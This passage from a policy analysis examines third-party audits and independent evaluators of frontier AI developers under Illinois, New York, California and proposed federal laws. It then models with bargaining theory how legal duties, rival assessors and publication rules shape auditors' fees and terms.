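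Some existing relationships are hard to classify. How Anthropic and Accenture structure their deal may determine whether their investment plans give either company a financial interest in the other. A developer that is only considering buying its auditor, as OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, doesn't yet own any of it.

The act also bans contingent fees, a sensible rule that OpenAI says it already follows with its assessors. But the developer still decides whether to rehire the auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and has a 90% chance of being rehired after a favorable report, but only a 50% chance after a critical one. A critical report would then cost the auditor an average of $400,000 in next year's fees, even though the developer pays this year's fee in full.

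### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the section on frontier AI frameworks. Section 10 requires a large developer to:

- publish a framework that covers ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of third parties
- follow that framework, review it every year and justify material changes
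- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

None of this requires the auditor to test a model. If a framework describes a test for cyberattack capabilities, the auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result as promised. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the test or decide whether a better one would have found more. The ban on misleading statements may give a determined auditor a reason to go further. For example, an auditor checking a claim that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons might want to see raw test results or hire an evaluator to repeat part of the work. The act doesn't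 forbid this, but the developer has no obvious duty to pay for it.

Developers that make clear promises are likely to fare worst in the audit. Suppose one developer promises an outside biology test before every release and skips one, while another promises outside tests "as appropriate" and has none all year. The auditor can report a deviation by the first developer but would struggle to find one by the second, whose model may be more dangerous. The audit therefore gives developers another reason to keep their promises about outside evaluation vague.

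The Illinois audit doesn't cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, because that is in section 15. This omission is strange, since a company has an obvious motive to keep quiet about an accident. It's even stranger because section 17 would let developers comply through an equivalent federal law only if that law required audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessments.

### Access, redactions and publication

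A developer must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. This improves on voluntary arrangements because an auditor that wants the full risk assessment behind a published summary now has a legal right to it. But the right covers "materials", and the act doesn't specifically mention staff interviews or access to models.

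The developer can also impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make auditors work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, stop them from keeping documents, and require confidentiality. Some of this is necessary, since a careless auditor could leak information that helps someone steal a model. But an auditor that can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it months later. The auditor could object that the act obliges it to follow professional auditing standards, which normally require auditors to document their evidence. An auditor with other clients could more easily insist on this than one that needs the contract.

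The final report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
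- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts.

The lead auditor must sign and certify the results. The methods section could help an auditor in a dispute over access. For instance, if a developer withholds its records on a failed safeguard, the auditor can warn that it will mention the gap in the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website. An auditor doesn't have to negotiate for publication, as METR had to with OpenAI, and the developer can't block an unwelcome conclusion by refusing permission. The EU Code requires less disclosure, since signatories only sometimes have to publish a summary of their Model Reports.

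The developer makes the redactions, though. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must also describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the information away. "Trade secrets" is the broadest of these grounds, because a developer could try to apply it to many details of its testing and safeguards.

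The developer also sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and it may apply the same redactions even when they request access to the report. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. But the audit provisions give them no right to demand one. The original New York act would have required developers to show officials their unredacted safety protocols.

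As a result, only the auditor and the developer are sure to know what was redacted. If the auditor thinks the redactions hide a serious violation, it has no clear way to tell the state. The act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's safety staff but not the auditor. The general Illinois whistleblower law, which the act amends, should protect the auditor's employees from retaliation by their firm, but it doesn't stop the developer from dropping the firm.

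### Choosing, keeping and dismissing the auditor

The act sets no minimum or maximum term for an auditor and has no rule on dismissal. If an audit is going badly, the developer could end the contract and hire another firm. The developer has to publish only after it receives a report, so the public might never learn of the first audit.

No state body licenses, approves or assigns auditors under the Illinois act. (California has since passed rules on who may conduct AI audits, but these don't require developers to obtain one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.) The Illinois act also doesn't ban auditors from consulting for the same client, unless that work counts as a financial interest. A firm could help a developer write its framework for $5 million and then audit the developer's compliance with it for $1 million.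 The audit report would have to disclose the audit team members' conflicts of interest, but it might not include a consulting contract held by another part of the firm.

In Illinois, the developer pays its auditor directly. The state could instead have hired the auditors itself and charged developers fees to cover the cost. The act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it through fees to the emergency management agency.

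The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. The smallest developers the audit rules cover have $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for them, compared with a maximum of at least 3% in the EU.

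A developer can be fined for failing to have an audit. Refusing an auditor a particular document is not a listed violation, though the attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary records doesn't meet the act's requirements. A thorough audit may well cost more than $1 million, so the first fine alone might not be enough to make a developer buy one. Most developers would surely still comply, since openly breaking a safety law would look terrible and later fines would be higher. But the fines alone give an auditor little power to demand a high fee or generous access.

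### Who supported the audit, and who opposed it

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill, which passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. OpenAI argued for a national standard that focuses on the most capable models, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). OpenAI has also proposed that Congress write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy at Anthropic, praised the bill's "enforceable accountability" and said he hoped other states and the federal government would build on it.

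The act's terms help explain why both companies supported it. They already published safety frameworks and worked with outside assessors, and under the act they can choose auditors they trust. The audit requirement also applies to competitors that have done less. Their support may still have been sincere, but they had much less to lose from this audit than from one by an examiner the state picked.

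The audit was the main point of dispute. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, similarly argued that the act relies on a profession that doesn't exist. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that lawmakers had found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*).

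Capable firms may exist, as Didech says, and still have no agreed standard to apply, as TechNet says. The lack of a standard matters less for a compliance audit than it would for a general judgment about whether a model is safe. Even without a national standard, an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised to run. The need for a standard is greater when the auditor assesses internal controls or has to interpret a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards. The act doesn't direct any agency to write such a standard. From January 2029, the emergency management agency must report every year and recommend any changes to the act it thinks necessary, and it could use those reports to propose one.

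Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak, because the audit applies only to developers that have trained a model above the computing threshold and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon was also concerned that an extra requirement in Illinois would disrupt the common standard among states. This concern is stronger, because Illinois added a duty that California and New York lacked, although a developer operating in all three states could use one audit to reassure all three governments.

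Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, supported the audit. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified that three leading developers had reported their own models could give meaningful help with building a biological weapon. Jon Iwry, a fellow at a University of Pennsylvania research lab on AI accountability, called many of the bill's requirements modest for technology on this scale.

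Lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. According to CBS News, the changes clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, and delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the wording, compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which risk their reputation when they sign off on a company's accounts. The group notes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. But this risk deters bad audits only if someone can discover them, and the developer's redactions could make that harder.

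### New York's second attempt

In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, RAISE Act 2.0. It would require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The examiners would check whether a developer's claims about risk are sound, which goes further than checking whether the developer followed its own framework.

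Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as a company's researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them". He cited the Hugging Face investigation, in which the outside researchers, including METR staff, had little time and limited access to company information.

The bill would also change which companies need an outside assessor. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, whatever their revenue. The Illinois act exempts a well-funded company that trains a frontier model but has no product on sale, unless its affiliates bring the group's revenue above $500 million. Such a company might have little reason to seek an outside assessment voluntarily, since it has no customers to reassure.

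New York's proposed fines are far higher than those in Illinois, at up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS calculates in *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. With fines that large, few developers would choose to go without an examiner. A licensed examiner could then ask for much better terms than an Illinois auditor could, unless many other firms also held licenses.

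## Does licensing or registering assessors limit the developer's choice?

In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate assessors but still let developers choose their own or go without one. AB 1405 requires compliance auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets the state designate qualified assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The laws could matter more later, because two federal proposals and one in a report from the governor's administration would require some developers to use licensed IVOs.

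### Registration for auditors

From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published framework under SB 53 would probably count, but METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would not. An organization that only evaluates models therefore probably does not have to register.

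Registering is easy. An auditor has to list its services, any certifications, the California laws it audits under and the procedure it follows. It also pays an annual fee, which can't exceed what the scheme costs to run. It doesn't need to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience, and the agency must publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem. The agency will therefore turn away very few firms at the start, and a developer will have about as many auditors to choose from as before.

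The rules that apply after registration are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take on a client if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
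- It may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The ban on auditing one's own work rules out an arrangement that the Illinois act apparently allows, in which a firm writes a developer's framework and then audits compliance with it. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bars them until the audit ends.

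Two other rules should help auditors negotiate. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years, and their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. If a developer wanted its auditor to leave all notes on the developer's premises, every registered auditor would have to refuse, so the developer couldn't switch to a less careful one.

These protections have limits. The auditor delivers its report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send a copy to the state, so a developer that voluntarily commissions an audit can keep a bad result to itself. The law stops auditing firms from silencing employees who report violations by the firm, but it doesn't protect reports about the developer.

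### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and their firms must also register, but the rules are easier for them to meet. The law treats them as independent if they follow their profession's standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It also treats their reports as adequate if the reports cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

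There is a reasonable case for this exemption. Unlike most AI evaluators, accountants already have detailed rules on independence and a state board that can discipline them. A second set of rules on the same subjects would add cost and might add little protection.

But the exemption also covers any independence standards the agency adds later. Suppose that in 2030 the agency bans auditors from selling consulting services to a developer they audit. A small specialist firm would have to stop consulting for the developers it audits, while an accounting firm could continue if the accountancy rules allowed it. This would give accounting firms a commercial advantage, even though the new rule might be most useful for them because they often sell consulting as well as audits.

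### Designation for evaluators

SB 813 deals with a different skill. An IVO is an assessor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". Anthropic, which supported the bill, explained in a letter that audits assess internal controls, while IVOs can test the models themselves and "check the homework" of developers. The law makes clear that an IVO doesn't have to carry out compliance audits to register, so a group like METR could probably qualify. The drafting is slightly confusing, though, because the law also defines an IVO as a type of "AI auditor", which means someone who conducts covered audits.

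Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage an IVO to develop or release a model. A developer that wants one chooses, hires and pays it directly.

The agency must publish criteria for designation. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each year an IVO must report on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

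If a developer proposes terms that would prevent proper documentation, an IVO can reply that it might lose its designation by accepting them. This argument is less convincing than it would be from a registered auditor, because the developer can instead hire an evaluator that never applied for designation.

### What happened to "financial dependence"

The only dependence that disqualifies an IVO under the final version of SB 813 is "operational or management dependence". Press accounts have included financial dependence, but the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers removed the word "financial" from this phrase at a late stage.

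A version from late August 2026 defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which is almost exactly the wording of the EU Code. The final amendments, on 26 August, moved independence from the definition to the criteria for designation, in new wording that left out "financial". They also required an IVO to make sure financial relationships don't affect its judgment, allowed it to accept payment from the company at "reasonable market rates", and banned contingent fees.

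Lawmakers therefore replaced a broad ban on financial dependence with narrower rules about money. The law now makes clear that an ordinary fee doesn't disqualify an IVO, a question the EU Code leaves open. The drawback is that the agency has lost its simplest reason for rejecting an assessor that gets, say, 80% of its income from one developer. It could still object that the relationship affects the assessor's judgment, but that is much harder to show than a percentage of income.

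The independence criterion's new position in the text also gives the agency more discretion. Under the earlier version, an assessor that was financially dependent on a developer could not count as an IVO for that developer. Under the final law, the agency must "consider" whether an assessor meets the criterion. The agency could use this discretion to be stricter, because the criteria in the law are only a minimum. It could probably add a limit on the share of income that an IVO may receive from one client.

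The "reasonable market rates" rule will be difficult to apply while there is hardly a market. Suppose only one IVO can test for biological risk, similar work in other fields costs $300,000, and the IVO asks for $2 million. The developer could object that this rate isn't reasonable, and the IVO could answer that the market rate for a scarce service is whatever customers will pay. If the agency agrees with the developer, the rule will stop IVOs from using scarcity to raise their fees. The rule has a good purpose, which is to stop developers from buying friendly reports with inflated fees. IVOs may also charge nothing, as METR does.

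### What an audit is worth in court

A developer might hire an assessor voluntarily if the result protected it from lawsuits. The first version of SB 813 to address AI, in March 2025, would have had California's attorney general designate private certifiers. Certification would have been a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had engaged in intentional misconduct.

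The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in its analysis that this amounted to near total immunity. It gave the example of a company that puts a certified AI system in its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles onto public streets anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also predicted that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards.

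McNerney first weakened the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the other side could rebut with evidence. In the final law, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can consider the audit and still find the developer liable.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim that it would lose without a defense. A complete defense would save it an average of $5 million a year. An audit that only cut its chance of losing from 100% to 90% would save it $500,000. The developer would therefore pay far less for an assessment under the final law than under the original bill.

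This probably made the law better, even though it reduced the demand for assessors. A developer that can buy immunity has a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier, and assessors would have had to compete on leniency. The final wording may not change much in practice because, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out, courts can already consider whether a defendant met industry standards. A critical report might even help the other side in a lawsuit, which would give some developers a reason not to commission one.

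The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued instead that the same clause could make voluntary audits an expectation in practice, because it gives undefined standards a role in lawsuits. This could happen if most large developers had audits and juries began to wonder why one company didn't. It would take years, though, and would push developers to get some audit rather than a demanding one.

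### The governor's order and the November report

Governor Gavin Newsom sped up both laws nine days after they were approved. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The agency must open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The order doesn't change the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins in January 2029, so auditors will be able to register for about a year before they have to.

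The order also required the agency to consult national experts on making assessment compulsory. They were to consider whether California should require large frontier developers to embed IVOs in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations, and whether developers should need independent verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO considers adequate. The order also covered a frontier-model "kill switch", which IVOs would check regularly.

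The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026, and Newsom released it two days later. The agency wrote it with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.

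Under these proposals, licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, assess developers continually, and have sufficient access to their models. They would also give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency. This would go well beyond Illinois's law, which lets the developer redact the audit report before the state sees it. An assessor that reports directly to the regulator has less need to negotiate publication rights with the developer, although the public might still learn little.

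The state could revoke an IVO's license if it lost its independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests considering whether officials should assign evaluations to IVOs instead of letting developers hire them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This is the only recommendation that would clearly stop developers from choosing their assessors, and it is one of the most tentative. Developers would apparently still pay, since the report proposes a surcharge on their auditor fees to fund a public computing project.

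Rif Saurous, who works at METR, gave evidence for the concern behind that suggestion at a California Senate hearing in October, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Bauer-Kahan had earlier relayed similar comments from evaluators she didn't name. METR doesn't accept fees from developers, so a group's need for access can be enough to create the pressure.

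The report's recommendations are not binding. California's legislators can introduce bills based on them starting on 7 December 2026. Until one passes, a developer in California can still refuse to work with any IVO.

### The federal proposals

Two proposals in Congress would combine licensing with a duty to use licensed assessors. One is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state bill of that name, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice.

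Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the act and, unlike an Illinois auditor, would also have to check whether its safety framework was adequate. A developer that kept every promise in a vague framework could therefore still get a bad report. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to staff and unredacted documents. The IVO's results would go to the center, which could refer problems to the US attorney general for enforcement.

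The developer would still choose among the licensed IVOs. If the center licensed ten, a developer unhappy with one could hire any of the other nine. The twice-yearly cycle might give the developer more chances to switch than an annual audit would, unless the center wrote rules against switching.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would require audits for large developers and licensed IVOs for very large ones. This could suit a young profession, since the scarcest assessors would work on the companies with the most resources. The bill also includes conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly federal study of the market for assessors. The study would be useful because the case for strict licensing depends on how many capable assessment firms there are, and legislators have so far had to rely on sponsors' assurances and opponents' warnings.

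The FRONTIER Act would also preempt, or override, state law on the subjects it covers. Preemption could help assessors by giving them one license and one set of rules for the whole country, so a small evaluator would not have to apply separately in California and New York. But if the federal terms were weak, states might lose the power to improve them. Preemption could block New York's proposal for state-licensed examiners before any examinations took place, depending on how broadly Congress worded it.

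Neither proposal has become law. For now, a developer that dislikes California's designated IVOs has no federal duty to hire a different one.

### Would stricter licensing help assessors?

Licensing raises fees only if it leaves developers with very few choices. In the earlier example of three competing assessors, if licensing excluded two, the third could demand a much higher price. If it excluded only one, the remaining two would still compete, and the price might hardly change.

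Licensing can improve terms other than price even when many firms hold licenses. Suppose a license required every IVO to keep the right to publish its conclusions. Ten IVOs could still undercut each other on price, but none could accept a contract that let the developer veto publication. This would probably do more for public safety than higher fees. SB 813 contains no such condition. The agency could consider one when it writes the criteria, but it would have little effect in a voluntary scheme, because developers that want a veto can hire an assessor without a designation.

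Anthropic has proposed something close to this. Its June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would have governments explore licensing for evaluators and provide public or pooled funding for them. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish mostly freely, including about the developer's behavior during the review. These terms are considerably better than those in SB 813, which Anthropic also supported as a first step.

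The main practical objection is that there may be too few assessors. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote in a letter opposing AB 1405 that the AI auditing field is "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct, and the resources to audit complex systems. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct and owe clients a duty of confidentiality.

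The Assembly committee replied that companies' complaints about the lack of a framework were a reason to create one. It noted that, as of July 2026, California had not enacted any of several bills that would have required independent AI audits. SB 53 once included an annual audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but lawmakers removed it. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee and wrote AB 1405, so it was partly defending her bill. Its argument still answers the trade groups' letter well, because registration and conduct rules supply some of what the groups asked for. It explains less convincingly why the earlier mandates failed, since companies may also have opposed them because audits are expensive and intrusive.

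The Chamber also objected to the seven-member commission that SB 813, as then drafted, would have created to write safety standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and it asked whether the standards would go through the normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. McNerney argued that the bill would let independent experts and academics adapt standards quickly as the technology changed.

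Lawmakers largely addressed the Chamber's complaint. They dropped the commission, gave the work to an existing agency, and told it to consider existing standards and align with them where practicable. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things about frontier models that officials don't, but they will also help write the criteria for the people who assess their employers. They could push for criteria that suit the assessors their companies already use.

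The Business Software Alliance still opposed the final bill. It thought a state-specific scheme was premature and that the bill didn't do enough to ensure that IVOs were competent. These criticisms are in some tension, because stricter competence tests would make the state's scheme more elaborate and even fewer assessors could pass them.

A shortage of IVOs could delay releases if their use became compulsory. Suppose five developers each release three models a year, and each model needs 20 working days of testing by a biology team. The testing would take 300 working days, but one team has only about 250 a year, so if only one team were qualified, some releases would have to wait. The team could charge a lot, but developers and their customers would also press the government to waive the rule. A waiver would restore the developers' outside option, as the EU Code's failed-search exemption does.

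A coalition of California advocacy groups had already warned that the first version of SB 813 might leave too few certifiers. It said it wasn't clear that any organization could meet the requirements, except perhaps Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee had warned of the opposite problem, that certifiers might compete to be lenient. Either could happen, depending on how strict the criteria are and how many firms apply. To avoid both, the agency would need to designate enough IVOs for developers to get their models tested on time, and be willing to remove the lenient ones.

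Strict licensing would favor large accounting firms. They have staff who handle applications, experience with audit standards, and enough other clients to survive a long wait for approval. A small evaluator might have better biologists but nobody to write a conflict-of-interest policy. The instruction to align with existing audit standards also favors firms that already use them, and the accountants' exemption in AB 1405 gives those firms a further advantage in compliance work. SB 813 is more neutral, because its final amendments removed a line naming accountants as a separate group for the agency to consult.

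An accounting firm could hire the evaluator's biologists or bring the evaluator in as a subcontractor. This could give the developer a thorough test and a well-documented report. But the evaluator would then depend on the firm for work, and the firm on the developer, so the people running the tests might have even less say over access and publication than they have now.

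## When would a legal duty improve an evaluator's terms?

A law that makes developers buy an assessment raises the assessor's fee only if developers have few assessors to choose from. A law that also sets terms for every assessor, such as publication of the findings, can help assessors even in a crowded market. A simple economic model of bargaining can quantify both effects.

### Splitting the gain from a deal

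Nash's 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem* considers two people who can cooperate in more than one way that benefits both. A developer and an assessor are in this position if a report is worth more to the developer than it costs the assessor to produce. Any price between those two amounts leaves both better off, so both want a deal but disagree about the price. Nash assumed that both sides are rational and equally skilled at bargaining. If they also have the same attitude to risk, they would probably split the gain equally.

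*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys later work in which economists got almost the same result by modeling the haggling itself. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each round of delay makes the money worth a little less to them, say 10% less. The first proposer has to offer the other person as much as that person could get by refusing and proposing in the next round. If the first proposer keeps a share x, the other person gets 1 − x, which has to equal 0.9x, so x is 1/1.9, or about 53%. When offers follow each other faster, the money loses less value each round and the split gets closer to half.

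Now let c be the assessor's cost and L the amount the developer loses if there is no deal. L might include sales to customers who expect an outside report, damage to the developer's reputation, and any fine. At a price p, the developer gains L − p and the assessor gains p − c. If the two gains are equal, then

p = (L + c)/2

In this invented example, the only real number is the $1 million penalty, the maximum for a first violation of the Illinois act. Suppose an assessment costs the assessor $1 million, and a developer would lose $1.5 million by going without one, even with no legal duty to get it. The price is $1.25 million, and each side gains $250,000. Then a law makes the assessment compulsory, and the developer is certain to pay the $1 million penalty if it doesn't get one. The developer's loss from going without, L, rises to $2.5 million and the price rises to $1.75 million, so the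 assessor gains another $500,000, half the penalty.

A real developer couldn't be certain of paying the full $1 million penalty, because the Illinois General Assembly tied the amount to the severity of the violation. If the developer thought it had a one-in-five chance of paying the full amount, L would rise by only $200,000 and the price by $100,000.

### What a rival does to the price

These prices assume that the developer can't hire anyone else. Muthoo (2000) explains the effect of an alternative with the sale of a house. The seller would accept anything above £50,000, the buyer would pay up to £70,000, and they would normally settle on £60,000. If a second buyer offers a fixed £59,000, the price stays at £60,000, because the first buyer knows the seller wouldn't turn down £60,000 for £59,000. If the second buyer offers £65,000, the first buyer has to match it. An alternative improves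 your deal only if it is better than the deal you would get without it, which Muthoo calls the outside option principle.

The outside option principle has some experimental support. An older convention in economics treated each side's outside option as a guaranteed minimum and split the remaining gain, so even a poor alternative would shift the price. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions, and the outside option principle did well.

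A developer's outside option is often a rival assessor. Suppose a rival is willing to do the job for $1.2 million. Without the legal duty, the first assessor has to lower its price from $1.25 million to $1.2 million. With the duty, it would like to charge $1.75 million, but the developer can still get a report from the rival for $1.2 million. The price is therefore $1.2 million with or without the duty. Even a fine of hundreds of millions, which is possible under EU law, wouldn't change this.

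A more expensive rival leaves the assessor some room. If the rival asked for $1.6 million, it would be irrelevant without the duty, but would set the price with it:

| | No legal duty | Certain $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No usable rival | $1.25 million | $1.75 million |
| Rival asks for $1.6 million | $1.25 million | $1.6 million |
| Rival asks for $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

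A legal duty and a shortage of rivals therefore each increase the other's effect on the evaluator's price. If the $1.2 million rival disappears and nobody replaces it, the price rises by $50,000 without the duty and by $550,000 with it.

The duty can still bring assessors work. A developer that would lose only $600,000 by going without a report wouldn't voluntarily pay $1.2 million for one. If going without one also carried a guaranteed $1 million penalty, the developer would lose $1.6 million, so it would buy the report. The assessor gets a new customer, but that customer can easily go to another assessor.

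### Adding publication to the bargain

Suppose publishing the findings has a 5% chance of losing the developer $10 million in business, for an average cost of $500,000. The first assessor insists on publication, but the rival doesn't and still asks for $1.2 million.

The developer will compare the total cost of each assessor. The rival costs $1.2 million. The first assessor costs its fee plus $500,000, so it can charge at most $700,000 to compete. But the work costs it $1 million, so it would lose at least $300,000 on the job. It has to drop its demand or lose the client. The penalty doesn't help the first assessor, because the developer can avoid the penalty by hiring the rival.

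Without a rival, the assessor could have kept its demand for publication. The compulsory report would be worth $2 million to the developer after the cost of publication, so the price would be $1.5 million instead of $1.75 million, and the two sides would split that cost equally. When assessors compete, one that insists on publication bears the whole cost.

Now suppose the law requires publication whoever does the assessment. Hiring the rival would cost the developer $1.7 million in total, so the first assessor can again charge $1.2 million. The developer will accept this, since going without a report would cost it $2.5 million. The assessor's fee is no higher than if it had not demanded publication, but it no longer has to give up publication to get the job.

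Mandated demand, a duty to buy an assessment, therefore differs from mandated minimum terms, which apply whichever assessor the developer hires. When assessors compete, minimum terms can matter more to them than demand. The same reasoning applies to access, time and scope. A rule giving every evaluator 20 working days and a version of the model without safeguards would make it harder to sell a superficial test as a substitute for a thorough one.

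Minimum terms work best when the developer is also legally required to buy an assessment. Without that duty, a report in this example is worth $1.5 million to the developer. Publication reduces that to $1 million, which equals the cost of the work and leaves no gain for the developer and evaluator to share. If publication reduced the value any further, the developer would not buy a report. A publication rule in a voluntary scheme could therefore reduce the number of assessments, which California should consider before adding one to its own scheme.

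The Illinois act combines a duty to buy an audit with a duty to publish a redacted report, so an auditor doesn't have to accept a lower fee in exchange for publication. The EU Code sets minimum terms for access and time but is weaker on publication, so an EU evaluator that wants to publish its full findings may still have to compete with others that don't.

Competition also shifts to the terms the law doesn't set. Illinois auditors can't win a client by agreeing to keep the whole report secret, but they could signal that they rarely object to redactions or ask to interview staff. To protect careful auditors, a legislator would have to look for the terms on which careless ones could still win clients by being more lenient.

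### Exemptions, fines and deadlines

An exemption reduces L because the developer can go without an assessment at a lower cost. Suppose a developer uses the EU Code's failed-search exemption, and the extra caution and paperwork cost it $200,000 instead of a $1 million penalty. An evaluator without rivals could then charge $1.35 million rather than $1.75 million. With a rival at $1.2 million, the exemption wouldn't affect the price.

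Large fines may be more useful for protecting minimum terms than for raising fees. In the example with the $1.2 million rival, the developer loses $2.5 million if it goes without a report, so it will accept terms that cost it up to $1.3 million rather than break the law. Publication, at an average cost of $500,000, is well within that limit. But if the developer already suspects that the assessor will find a serious problem, and expects publication to cost it $5 million, it would lose less by paying the $1 million penalty and having no report. The developers with the most to hide therefore have the strongest reason to skip the assessment. A fine in the hundreds of millions would remove that temptation. Public suspicion of a company that openly skipped a compulsory audit would also help, and might well cost the company more than the Illinois penalty.

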